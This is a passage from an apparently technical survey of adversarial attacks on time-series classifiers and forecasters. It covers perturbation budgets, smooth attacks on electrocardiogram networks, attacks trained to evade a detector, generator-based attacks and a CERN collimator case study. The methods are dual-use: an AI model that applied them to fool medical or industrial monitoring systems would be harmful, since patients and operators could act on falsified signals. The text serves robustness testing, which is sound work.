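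Take a series with a single pulse, and compare it with a copy in which the pulse comes one step late and a copy with a jagged perturbation of size 1:

| Series | Values | Largest change | Squared Euclidean | DTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | | | |
| Late pulse | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Jagged | 1, −1, 6, −1, 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

For the late pulse, DTW pairs the original's second zero with two zeros of the copy, the pulse with the pulse, and the original's last two zeros with the copy's last zero. Every pair matches, so the DTW distance is 0. No alignment reduces the jagged copy's distance, because each of its values differs by at least 1 from every value in the original. The late pulse is ten times as large a change as the jagged copy under Euclidean distance, but no change under DTW.

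### Budgets that follow the scale of the series

Choosing a perturbation's unit comes before choosing its shape. A pixel budget of 8 grey levels allows the same size of change in every photograph, but a budget of 8 is large for a temperature and negligible for a city's electricity demand in megawatts.

One remedy is a budget proportional to each value, $|\delta_t|\le\rho\,|x_t|$, which turns the FGSM step into

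$$x'_t = x_t + \rho\,|x_t|\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t),$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at time $t$. This suits prices, where a 1% change means roughly the same at any level. It does not suit quantities with an arbitrary zero. With $\rho = 0.1$, a reading of 10 °C may move by 1 °C, but the same reading written as 283 kelvin may move by 28. And in a sales series, the attacker can never touch a day with no sales.

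Setting the budget in standard deviations, $|\delta_t|\le\rho\,s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the series, avoids both problems. It gives the same attack as standardising the series first and then using $\varepsilon=\rho$. The value of $s$ should come from a fixed stretch of data, such as the training set. If it were computed for each window, an observation in several overlapping windows could have a different budget in each.

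In their tests of pretrained forecasters, Zhang and colleagues instead scale the budget by the variance, setting $\varepsilon^* = \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{var}(x)$. Their stated aim is consistency across series of different scales, but the formula does not achieve it. Suppose a temperature series has a standard deviation of 2 °C and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The variance is 4, so the attacker may change each reading by up to 0.4 °C. In tenths of a degree, the same readings are 10 times larger and their variance is 100 times larger, so the budget becomes 40 tenths, or 4 °C. Changing the units has raised the budget from 0.2 standard deviations to 2.

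In general this budget equals $\varepsilon s$ standard deviations, so it is relatively larger for series recorded on larger numerical scales. Zhang and colleagues describe applying the perturbations to raw inputs, and their datasets range from energy and weather to web traffic and sales. Models can still be compared fairly on one dataset, because they all face the same budget, but comparisons between domains are unfair unless the data were standardised beforehand. Standardising a whole dataset only partly solves the problem, because $\mathrm{var}(x)$ refers to the individual input. A calm window with a standard deviation of 0.1 gets a budget of $0.1\varepsilon$ standard deviations, and a volatile one with a standard deviation of 3 gets $3\varepsilon$.

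The step size needs the same scaling as the budget, because 300 PGD steps of size 0.05 can move a value by at most 15 units, however large the budget is.

### Limits on how many time steps change

Zhang and colleagues combine the L-infinity budget with a limit on the share $r$ of the $L$ time steps that may change:

$$\|\delta\|_0\le rL,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Finding the best $rL$ positions is a combinatorial search, so they fix the positions in advance. By default the attacker gets the last $rL$ steps, because in their experiments the steps closest to the forecast were the most vulnerable. With fixed positions the projection in PGD is simple:

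$$\delta^{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta^k + \alpha\,m\odot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

Here the mask $m$ is 1 at the permitted steps and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\delta$ starts at zero outside the mask. The default also matches a plausible attacker who has just gained control of a sensor and cannot rewrite its earlier readings.

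Other attacks choose the positions from the data. Su and colleagues describe AAIM, which computes a perturbation for every time step, masks the steps to score their importance, and then restores all but the most important ones to their clean values. With several series, one can also limit which series the attacker may change. The attack in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2022) may not change the series whose forecast it targets, and may change only a small number of the others.

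Restricting the attack to part of the series can make it less successful. When Chen and colleagues shortened a perturbation of heart recordings from 30 seconds (9,000 samples) to 5 seconds (1,500 samples), the success rate dropped a lot for most pairs of true and target class. It hardly changed for some attacks aimed at the class "other rhythm", probably because that class covers so many kinds of signal.

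The choice of segment also affects the size of the perturbation. Gu and colleagues concentrate the perturbation on a shapelet, the stretch of a series that best separates one class from the others. On an electrocardiogram dataset, perturbing a random segment of equal length instead raised the L2 norm of the perturbation from 13.25 to 15.28 and slightly lowered the attack's success rate.

A sparse change can still be easy to see. Altering a single reading can put a visible spike on a chart, even though a single altered pixel is hard to notice in a photograph. A limit on the number of time steps changed therefore needs to be combined with a limit on the size of each change, and even the two together do not control the shape of the perturbation.

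### Smooth perturbations and the electrocardiogram

In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019; a version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020), Han, Hu and colleagues gave the first convincing demonstration that the shape of a change matters. They attacked a 13-layer convolutional network that had won a 2017 competition for detecting irregular heart rhythms in short single-lead recordings. Their baseline attack, which they call PGD although it starts from the clean recording, produced square-wave artefacts that no heart would generate.

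Smoothing a finished perturbation could easily remove the part that fools the network. Han and colleagues instead put the smoothing inside the attack:

$$x'(\theta) = x + \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\theta * K_j.$$

The $K_j$ are Gaussian kernels, which are sets of bell-shaped weights, and the convolution $*$ uses them to replace each value of $\theta$ with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack used five kernels, between 5 and 19 samples wide. The attacker takes sign steps on $\theta$ and clips $\theta$ to the budget. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is a smoothed version of the ordinary gradient, so isolated flips in sign tend to average out. Each kernel's weights are positive and sum to 1, so the smoothed perturbation also stays within $\varepsilon$.

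The attack changed the network's diagnosis for 74% of the test recordings that it had originally classified correctly. Two clinicians compared 250 pairs of original and altered recordings and judged, on average, that both recordings belonged to the same class in 246.5 of them. In another test, they identified the altered recording in a pair 95% of the time for the unsmoothed attack and 62% for the smoothed one, where guessing would give 50%. Two clinicians is a small panel, but the gap between the attacks is large, and few later papers have had specialists assess their examples.

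Chen and colleagues attacked a different network on recordings from the same competition and added a penalty on roughness to the attacker's objective. The penalty is the variance of the changes from one perturbation value to the next:

$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}).$$

A penalty on the squared differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation has a gradient proportional to $2\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}-\delta_{i+1}$ for every value $\delta_i$ except the first and last. In each descent step, the penalty therefore moves $\delta_i$ towards the average of its two neighbours, while the classification term moves it in the direction that raises the target class's score.

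The penalty limits the roughness of a change but not its size. Chen and colleagues point out that a constant offset scores zero because it preserves the shape of the recording. A steady ramp also scores zero, even though it changes the trend of a demand series. Chen and colleagues hold the mean and variance of the altered recording at 0 and 1, which prevents the attacker from exploiting an offset. A tester who reuses the penalty without that condition needs a separate limit on size.

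A survey of 57 people without medical training compared the smoothness penalty with a plain L2 penalty. For each of 600 originals, five people chose which of two altered recordings looked closer to it. The majority preferred the smooth version in 81.34% of cases. Three cardiologists also read a mixed set of 48 original and altered recordings and gave every altered recording, including the L2 examples, the same diagnosis as its original. This confirms that the attack preserved the correct label, but it doesn't show that smoothness helped.

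*Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) uses a fused-lasso penalty, whose smoothing term is the sum of absolute differences $\sum_i|\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}|$. Unlike the variance, this term penalizes one jump of 4 as much as four jumps of 1, so it limits constant wobbling but still permits an occasional sharp step.

Gu and colleagues argue the opposite, that people notice slow components, such as a shift in level, but mistake rapid oscillation for noise. Their attack converts the perturbation into a sum of cosine waves, sets the coefficients of the slowest quarter of the waves to zero and converts the result back. Across three datasets and three classifiers, it matched the success rates of earlier attacks with perturbations whose L2 norm was about 17.4% smaller.

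Han, Chen and Gu's groups all object to square waves, so they disagree less than it seems. Han and Chen's groups remove the wave's sharp edges, while Gu's group removes its flat tops. Which remedy works better surely depends on the underlying signal. Fast oscillation can blend into a noisy speech recording but will be obvious on a smooth curve, where a slow drift would go unnoticed. The evidence for smoothing the edges is stronger because some of it comes from human viewers. Gu and colleagues rely on numerical measures, one of which is the strength of the components their attack removes.

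### Measuring the change by DTW

None of these penalties stays small when a pulse moves in time. DTW does, but it is awkward to use in an attack because the best alignment changes with the perturbation, and finding it takes a number of operations that grows with the square of the series length. Soft-DTW is a differentiable approximation, but when Chen and colleagues tried it, one iteration took 12.28 seconds of processor time, compared with 0.05 seconds for the smoothness penalty.

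Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Dynamic Time Warping based Adversarial Framework for Time-Series Domain*, avoid the search. They draw one alignment $P$ at random, keep it for the whole attack and measure the distance along it:

$$\mathrm{dist}_P(x,x') = \sum_{(i,j)\in P} d(x_i,x'_j).$$

DTW is the minimum of this sum over all alignments, so any fixed alignment gives an upper bound. If $\mathrm{dist}_P$ is at most the budget, the DTW distance is too. The attacker runs gradient descent on

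$$L_{\text{label}}(x') + \alpha_1\,\mathrm{dist}_P(x,x') - \alpha_2\,\mathrm{dist}_{\text{diag}}(x,x').$$

The term $L_{\text{label}}$ falls as the target class's score overtakes the others, and stops falling once the lead reaches a set margin. With squared differences, the gradient of the middle term is $2\sum_{i:(i,j)\in P}(x'_j-x_i)$, so each value of the adversarial series moves towards the original values that the alignment pairs with it, including values from other time steps. The last term rewards Euclidean distance, computed along the diagonal alignment, and so pushes the attack towards examples that a Euclidean budget would exclude. Different random alignments produce different adversarial examples for the same series.

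On five datasets, including heart, epilepsy and racket-sport recordings, the white-box attack reached every target class for every input. The algorithm as printed penalises the DTW distance but never clips it, so the success rate needs to be reported with the distances to show how much the attack changed each series.

Belkhouja and colleagues also have an argument against Euclidean budgets that doesn't depend on visibility. In WISDM, a dataset of human activities recorded by accelerometers, some series from different classes lie within a Euclidean distance of 2 of each other. FGSM and PGD needed a budget of at least 2 to create successful adversarial examples for more than 70% of the series. A perturbation of that size might therefore turn a series from one activity into a valid example of another, in which case the classifier's new label would be correct.

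But this argument does not by itself favour DTW. The paper proves that, for the same numerical bound, DTW allows every series that the squared Euclidean distance allows, plus others. So any series of another class that falls within the Euclidean bound also falls within the DTW bound. DTW is safer only if it lets the attacker succeed with a smaller bound, or if the classes lie further apart under it. Belkhouja and colleagues offer some support for the second condition with a two-dimensional map of one dataset, on which the classes form tighter clusters under DTW.

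DTW can also treat large changes as small. In the five-value example, the DTW distance is zero whichever of the three inner positions the pulse occupies. Belkhouja and colleagues found that alignments far from the diagonal produced series that no longer resembled the original, and they excluded those alignments. Even moderate warping matters for some signals. Cardiologists rely on the intervals between heartbeats to recognise an irregular rhythm, and DTW discounts changes in those intervals.

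### Limits on summary statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*, give up comparing the series value by value. They require a set of statistics $S_i$ to stay close to those of the original:

$$|S_i(x')-S_i(x)|\le\varepsilon_i.$$

The statistics are the mean, the standard deviation, the root mean square, and either the skewness (how lopsided the values are) or the kurtosis (how heavy their extremes are). PGD cannot easily enforce such limits, because no operation as simple as clipping returns a series to both a given standard deviation and a given skewness. So the attack adds $\sum_i|S_i(x')-S_i(x)|$ to the loss and minimizes the total by gradient descent.

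It also replaces the added perturbation with a polynomial in the original values, $x' = \sum_k a_k x^k$, and adjusts the coefficients $a_k$ by gradient descent. The coefficients can differ between time steps. For a single series, an additive perturbation can produce any adversarial example that the polynomial can, since any $x'$ is $x$ plus the difference between them, though Belkhouja and Doppa argue otherwise. The polynomial is useful when the attacker reuses the same coefficients on many series, because the change then adapts to each of them.

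The experiments used nine datasets and polynomials of degree 1 and 2. In most settings, the attack produced the chosen class at least 70% of the time. It did worse on a dataset of chlorine concentrations and on one of synthetic control charts.

Limits on these statistics are too loose on their own to define a "small" change, because all of the statistics ignore the order of the values. If an attacker shuffles a heartbeat recording at random, its mean, standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis stay the same, but the result no longer looks like a heartbeat. The root mean square adds no further constraint, because the mean and standard deviation determine it. Belkhouja and Doppa began with a longer list that included the autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but dropped the statistics that were hard to match during optimisation. An attack that starts near the original and follows gradients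 will rarely end at a shuffled series, so its examples may look better than the limits guarantee.

### Attacking a detector at the same time

Sokerin and colleagues let a second network decide what is noticeable. They train a detector $D$ to estimate the probability that a series has been attacked, freeze it, and add it to the attacker's objective:

$$x^{k+1} = x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_x\big[L(f(x^k),y) - \beta\log D(x^k)\big]\Big).$$

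The step raises the classifier's loss and makes the detector less likely to flag the input, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A detector trained only on strong attacks would miss weak ones, so training starts with strong perturbations and reduces their strength by a fifth each time the detector's accuracy passes 90%.

They tested the attack on six datasets and four kinds of network. Efficiency is 1 minus the classifier's F1 score on the attacked series, and concealability is 1 minus the detector's F1 score. (F1 combines how many attacks the detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct.) The means were:

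| Attack | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth attack of Pialla and colleagues | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Iterated FGSM with detector term, summed | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Iterated FGSM with detector term, harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

In the last row the attacker maximises the harmonic mean of the two losses instead of their weighted sum. With either objective, the attack loses a modest amount of efficiency but becomes much harder to detect. The method did poorly when Sokerin and colleagues combined it with SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random changes to single values, apparently because these changes leave no regular pattern for the detector to learn.

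The concealment scores are less impressive than they look, because the same detector is used to guide the attack and to score it. A concealability of 0.878 corresponds to an F1 of 0.122, far below the F1 of about 0.5 that random guessing would give on equal numbers of clean and attacked series. The attack has learned to fool this detector, and a fresh one trained on the new examples might well recognise them. Sokerin and colleagues also selected the best iteration and settings for each attack by its combined score, which makes the results in every row look better.

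Their version of iterated FGSM has no clipping either. Forty steps of size 0.03 could move a value by 1.2, and only the detector term discourages a change that large. A tester who wants to limit the size of the change as well as evade the detector can keep the detector term and clip to a budget after each step.

### Where a budget can come from

None of these measures fits every domain. DTW can count a shift in time as small even when it would matter to a cardiologist or to a power-station operator expecting the evening peak. A smoothness penalty allows a false trend, while a limit on slow components prevents one but allows rapid fluctuations. If each research group picks the measure that suits its attack, robustness figures from different papers cannot be compared.

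A good way to set the budget is to base it on the measuring process instead of a theory of resemblance. If a thermometer is accurate to 0.5 °C, a budget of 0.5 °C means the same thing in any units and doesn't depend on how variable the weather is. Each altered reading is one the sensor could have produced. The full set of readings may still be suspicious, since real errors are not all at the limit. A tester can address this by also limiting the perturbation's L2 norm to $\sigma\sqrt L$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the sensor's noise and $L$ is the number of readings, so that the perturbation has no more total energy than ordinary noise.

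The attacker's physical access can also limit the perturbation. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who injects a signal into a heart monitor by electromagnetic interference. The monitor filters out slow drift below 0.05 Hz and mains hum at 50 or 60 Hz, so perturbations at those frequencies don't help the attacker. The attack removes them at every step by adding $h(\delta)$ instead of $\delta$, where $h$ is the filter. The attacker also doesn't know when the recording starts, so the objective averages over random time shifts of the perturbation. Chen and colleagues made each perturbation from one recording and applied it, at 200 random shifts, to 100 other recordings of the same class. The success rate was above 97% for every pair of true and target class. They had no equipment to perform the injection, so they simulated it, and the success rate doesn't account for losses between the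 transmitter and the electrodes.

Physical limits do not constrain an attacker who intercepts the data on its way to the model, because that attacker can write any number. The only remaining constraint is any inspection of the series before the model's output is used. If a person reads the chart, the budget needs to be tested with human viewers, as in the electrocardiogram studies. If software screens the data, the adversarial examples have to get past a detector that the attack did not train against. If nobody checks, the only budget is the valid range of the data.

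## Attacking time-series classifiers

The image attacks carry over to classifiers of complete series with their update rules and loss unchanged. The part that needs care is the scale. Most classifiers read normalised values $z = (x-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ a standard deviation, so the attack runs on $z$ but has to end with a signal $x'$:

1. Normalise the series $x$ exactly as the deployed classifier does.
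2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the value at each time step of $z$.
3. Move each value by the step size in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip each value to within $\varepsilon$ of its clean value, and go back to step 2 if the attack is iterative.
5. Convert the result to signal units, $x' = \mu + \sigma z'$.
6. Run $x'$ through the whole deployed pipeline and check the label again.

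The last step is redundant if $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are constants from the training set, because normalising $x'$ then gives exactly $z'$. Many pipelines instead compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each input, in which case the label can revert to the original.

### The first broad test

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) ran FGSM and iterated FGSM on 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series classification problems. The only earlier attack that they knew of used a single simulated dataset. They attacked ResNet, which has nine convolutional layers followed by an average over time. They set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ by analogy with image work. Most series in that version of the archive are already normalised, so $\varepsilon$ is about a tenth of a standard deviation.

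FGSM lowered accuracy by 43.2% on average, and iterated FGSM lowered it by 56.89%. These figures appear to be percentage points, because the reported losses of 56.7% and 66.7% on the Beef dataset correspond to exactly 17 and 20 of its 30 test series.

The attacks did not use the test labels, so they pushed each series away from the label ResNet had predicted. This limits how far accuracy can fall. In a two-class problem, flipping a wrong prediction makes it right, so an attack that flips every prediction turns 80% accuracy into 20%. On Ham, a dataset of spectra from Spanish and French dry-cured hams, iterated FGSM cut accuracy from 80% to 21%, so it must have flipped nearly every prediction.

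On Coffee, where an attacker might want to pass off Robusta beans as the more valuable Arabica, FGSM cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. On FordA, which contains recordings of engine noise, FGSM lowered accuracy by 57.9 percentage points and iterated FGSM by 70.2. With larger perturbation budgets on FordA, iterated FGSM brought accuracy close to zero, while FGSM stopped working well. Kurakin's group had seen a similar pattern on photographs.

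A few datasets were hard to attack. ResNet's accuracy on DiatomSizeReduction did not fall, but it was only 30% to begin with because the network had overfitted. Three of the six hardest datasets to attack were simulated. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggest that people designed those classes to look different, so a change too small to see cannot turn one into another. The second hardest was ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 values. One of these series needed a budget of at least 0.3. That fits the rule of thumb that the attacker's effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs. FordA series have 500 values, so the rule predicts that a 24-value series needs a budget about 4.6 times as large as a FordA series does.

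Ismail Fawaz and colleagues also tested transfer by feeding the examples made on ResNet to a fully convolutional network trained on the same data. Its accuracy fell by 38.2 points with the FGSM examples and by 42.8 with the iterated FGSM ones. For images, Dong's group had found that FGSM transferred better than iterated FGSM, which they attributed to iteration fitting the perturbation too closely to one model. The time-series results partly support that explanation, since FGSM kept 88% of its effect on the second network and iterated FGSM only 75%. But iterated FGSM was so much more effective on ResNet that it was still the stronger attack on the second network. The two networks have similar designs, so transfer to a recurrent network or a transformer could be much weaker.

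### Larger tests and what averages hide

*Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) used the same budget to attack InceptionTime, a newer convolutional network, on all 128 datasets of the enlarged archive. In a smaller experiment, the attacks targeted ResNet18 on two datasets from each of the archive's categories. The iterated attacks ran for 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.0005.

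| Target | Clean accuracy | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionTime | 0.823 | 0.486 | 0.453 | 0.437 |
| ResNet18 | 0.807 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.495 |

Iterating lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 points more than a single step did. In the 2019 test, the difference was 13.7 points. PGD and iterated FGSM gave similar results, which is unsurprising because Han started the perturbations within 0.001 of zero, a hundredth of the budget.

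An average over datasets can combine some on which the attack nearly always works with others on which the budget is too small to matter, so it doesn't show that these networks withstand attack on nearly half of all series. For example, a change of 0.1 would have a negligible effect on a dataset with raw values in the hundreds.

Averages can also hide differences between classes. *Adversarial Robustness in Biomedical Time-Series Models*, a dissertation on classifiers of heart and brain recordings, found that rare classes were disproportionately vulnerable. Perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz did the most damage in both kinds of recording. Attacks like the one by Gu and colleagues, which remove slow components to make the change harder to see, may therefore discard the most effective perturbations. For pen strokes, *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*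 (2026) questions whether added perturbations are appropriate and edits the series in time instead.

Some systems explain each label by highlighting the stretch of the series that mattered most, and users may rely on this explanation to spot an attack. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers* (2026) describes an attack on both the label and the explanation. In its main illustration, the attack changes the label from "normal" to "abnormal" and moves the highlighting to a stretch the attacker chose beforehand.

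### Training a generator to replace the gradient steps

All the gradient attacks above need access to the target and new backward passes for every series. Ding, Zhang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, call that level of access unrealistic. Baronov and colleagues try to avoid both costs with GENADA, which trains a second network, the generator $G$, to output the perturbation directly:

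$$\delta = \varepsilon\tanh(G(x)).$$

The tanh function keeps every value between −1 and 1, so the perturbation cannot exceed the budget. During training, the target classifier $f$ stays fixed while gradient descent adjusts the generator's parameters $\theta$ to make the wrong label more likely:

$$\min_\theta\; L\big(f(x+\varepsilon\tanh(G_\theta(x))),\,\neg y\big).$$

Here $\neg y$ is the opposite label, so the method as published covers only two-class problems. After training, the sign function replaces tanh and moves every value by the full $\varepsilon$. The sign function would not work during training because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

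The iterated version, iGENADA, applies the generator $T$ times with steps of size $\varepsilon/T$, each time to the series as altered so far. To save memory, training first backpropagates through only the last three steps, then adds one more step each epoch.

Baronov and colleagues tested three datasets from the UCR archive on a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer (PatchTST) and a convolutional network (ResCNN). They normalised the data and used budgets of 0.3 to 0.4, at least three times the 2019 budget. The table shows the fraction of series whose predicted label changed:

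| Dataset and target | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | GENADA | iGENADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 0.361 | 0.113 | 0.185 | 0.674 |
| PowerCons, PatchTST | 0.382 | 0.674 | 0.661 | 0.572 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 0.382 | 0.887 | 0.456 | 0.744 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.713 | 0.773 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.773 | 0.907 |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 0.064 | 0.989 | 0.873 | 0.773 |
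| Strawberry, LSTM | 0.824 | 0.873 | 0.789 | 0.757 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 0.629 | 0.893 | 0.951 | 0.900 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 0.227 | 0.969 | 0.973 | 0.530 |

Iterated FGSM, with ten steps, did best in six of the nine cases, even though the comparison favours the generators by using the best result from several architectures for each of their figures. In the first row, however, iterated FGSM changed only 11.3% of the labels, fewer than single-step FGSM, while iGENADA changed 67.4%. Iterated FGSM therefore missed many of the LSTM's adversarial examples, possibly because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are uninformative.

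The generators were the fastest attacks at run time. A single forward pass through GENADA's generator replaces ten forward and ten backward passes through the target. Training the generator takes far more computation. Performance typically levelled off after 10 to 100 epochs, which for Strawberry's 613 training series means roughly 6,000 to 61,000 backward passes through the target. Ten-step iterated FGSM needs 3,700 to attack all 370 test series. A generator suits an attacker who must alter a long stream of series quickly, but a tester with one test set will probably finish sooner with iterated FGSM.

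GENADA is also not fully black-box, since training the generator requires the target's gradients. A distilled version needs them only once, to run iterated FGSM on the training series. It stores the resulting perturbations and trains the generator to reproduce them by minimising the squared error. This version keeps tanh after training because the stored perturbations include values between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which the sign function cannot produce. On Strawberry the best distilled generators nearly matched iterated FGSM, but they did worse on the smaller datasets. Baronov and colleagues argue that a perfect copy cannot beat the attack it imitates, but one of their architectures copied iterated FGSM imperfectly and beat it on two Strawberry targets.

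### How normalisation changes values the attacker did not touch

Consider a pipeline that normalises each window by its own mean and standard deviation. The window 9, 11, 9, 11 has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, so the network reads −1, 1, −1, 1. The attacker raises the last reading to 12. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, the network would read a 2 at the end. In fact the mean rises to 10.25 and the standard deviation to about 1.30, and all four values change:

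| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signal | 9 | 11 | 9 | 12 |
| What the attacker expects the network to read | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| What the network reads | −0.96 | 0.58 | −0.96 | 1.35 |

The fourth value moves by only 0.35 instead of 1, and the second moves by 0.42 although the attacker did not change it. No signal could produce the expected row, because a normalised window always has mean 0 and the expected row has mean 0.25.

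An attack can account for this by differentiating through the normalisation. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$, and $W$ the number of readings in the window. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} = \frac1\sigma\Big(g_i - \frac1W\sum_j g_j - \frac{z_i}{W}\sum_j g_j z_j\Big).$$

An attack that treats $\mu$ and $\sigma$ as constants keeps only the first term, $g_i/\sigma$. The second term accounts for the change in the mean and the third for the change in the standard deviation. Omitting them can make the attack useless. If every $g_i$ is positive, for example, FGSM raises all the readings by the same amount. The label may change when the attacker computes it with the old $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but the real pipeline subtracts the new mean, which removes the perturbation completely.

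*NP-Free* (2023), which proposes an alternative to this kind of normalisation, points out that it magnifies any noise in a flat series. If a nearly flat window of temperatures has a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, an attacker allowed to change each reading by 0.5 °C can determine most of the shape that the network sees. If the limit were 0.1 standard deviations instead, the attacker could change each reading by only 0.01 °C.

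### False successes in a classifier for collimator alignment

Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, measured how far preprocessing can distort a robustness test. In CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, bent crystals called crystal collimators steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. This steering, called channelling, works only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate the crystal to find the right one while two monitors record beam losses, one near the crystal and one at the absorber. A convolutional network labels each window of the two signals as channelling, a weaker effect called a partial well, or no channelling. According to CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC*, the control software already includes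 such a classifier, which detected channelling in a test with lead-ion beams.

The pipeline normalises each channel of a window separately and then adds zeros on the left until the window has 630 time steps. This padding causes a second problem for attacks, because the network's gradient is generally non-zero there too, so PGD will perturb time steps that correspond to no sensor reading.

The threat model reflects how the monitors behave. Fluctuations in the beam affect both of them together, while electronic noise affects each one separately. For time $t$ and channel $c$, the perturbation is

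$$\delta_{t,c} = \sigma_c\,(\varepsilon^{\text{com}}u_t + \varepsilon^{\text{ind}}v_{t,c}),\qquad |u_t|\le1,\; |v_{t,c}|\le1,$$

with $\varepsilon^{\text{com}} = 0.10$ for the shared part and $\varepsilon^{\text{ind}} = 0.02$ for the separate parts. Fink and colleagues place this formula, the normalisation and the padding in front of the network as one differentiable layer. PGD then searches over $u$ and $v$, and its gradients pass through the entire pipeline.

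Fink and colleagues ran PGD from two toolkits, Foolbox and ART, on 296 test windows and reported two measures of robustness. The network's clean accuracy was 0.939. Tool-reported robust accuracy is the fraction of test windows for which the attack software finds no adversarial example in the space it searches. For pipeline-checked robust accuracy, they converted every candidate back into a signal and counted it as adversarial only if the threat model allowed it and it changed the label assigned by the deployed pipeline.

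| What the attack models | Toolkit | Tool-reported | Pipeline-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline and threat model | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Full pipeline and threat model | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation held constant | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to change | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| Uniform budget of 0.12, with masking and renormalisation | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
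| Uniform budget of 0.12, without either | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

The last row shows what a tester gets by running a standard toolkit on the network. The software reported success on 90.5% of the windows, but only 23.3% passed the check.

If an attack ignores the pipeline, the tool-reported robust accuracy is too low, but checking the candidates afterwards gives a figure that is too high. When PGD in ART could change the padding, the checked robust accuracy was 0.919, compared with 0.838 for the attack on the full pipeline. PGD had relied on changes that the pipeline discards, so it missed real adversarial examples.

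The uniform budget with masking and renormalisation shows a gap in the check. It lets the two monitors move in opposite directions by 0.12 standard deviations each, a difference of 0.24, while the structured threat model allows a difference of at most 0.04. Yet robust accuracy stayed at 0.669 after the check. Fink and colleagues describe the check as covering the padding and the limit for each channel, which would let such candidates pass.

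The choice of software also mattered. With the same PGD settings, Foolbox found adversarial examples for 13 more windows than ART did. The robust accuracy measured with each library is an upper bound on the true value, so the lower figure, from Foolbox, is the better estimate.

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PGD examples generated during training:

| Shared and separate budgets | Original network | Fine-tuned network |
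|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.939 | 0.943 |
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

Fine-tuning raised robust accuracy at every budget without lowering clean accuracy, and it reportedly worked better than full adversarial training. At the largest budget the gain was 18.6 points, but PGD still succeeded on 42% of the windows.

### An attack on a running signal

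Operators watch how the probability of channelling changes as the window slides along the signal, so they could dismiss a label that flips once and then recovers. Fink and colleagues therefore define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive windows that are all adversarial and in which each reading keeps the same altered value from one window to the next. They expected such runs because neighbouring windows differ so little. If the network reacts to a pattern wherever it appears in the window, moving the window one step should not undo the attack.

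As a proof of concept, they took one recorded scan containing all three classes and optimised a single perturbation jointly over windows 190 to 205, with the same budget per reading as in the main experiment. Throughout those windows, the prediction changed from channelling to partial well, and the class probabilities moved smoothly. The rest of the scan was essentially unaffected. An operator who trusted this output would miss the correct angle and have to repeat the scan.

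We cannot tell from one scan how often such an attack would succeed. The optimisation also had access to the whole recording, including readings that arrive only after the classifier has labelled window 190. An attacker altering a live signal would have to choose each altered reading before seeing the ones that follow.

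## Attacking forecasters whose input windows overlap

Neighbouring forecasting windows share almost all their readings, so running an image attack on each window separately usually produces altered windows that could not all come from the same series. Fink and colleagues avoided this in the collimator test by optimising one perturbation over 16 windows of a single scan. A forecaster's test set can contain thousands of overlapping windows, so the perturbation has to be consistent along the whole series.

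### Conflicting changes to the same reading

Take a forecaster that extends the latest change in a straight line, predicting $2v_t - v_{t-1}$ from the last two readings. The readings are 10, 12 and 13, and the attacker may change each by at most 1 and wants the forecasts to be too high. Since the newer reading has a positive weight and the older one a negative weight, FGSM raises the first and lowers the second in every window:

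| Clean window | Clean forecast | Altered window | Forecast after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12 | 14 | 9, 13 | 17 |
| 12, 13 | 14 | 11, 14 | 17 |

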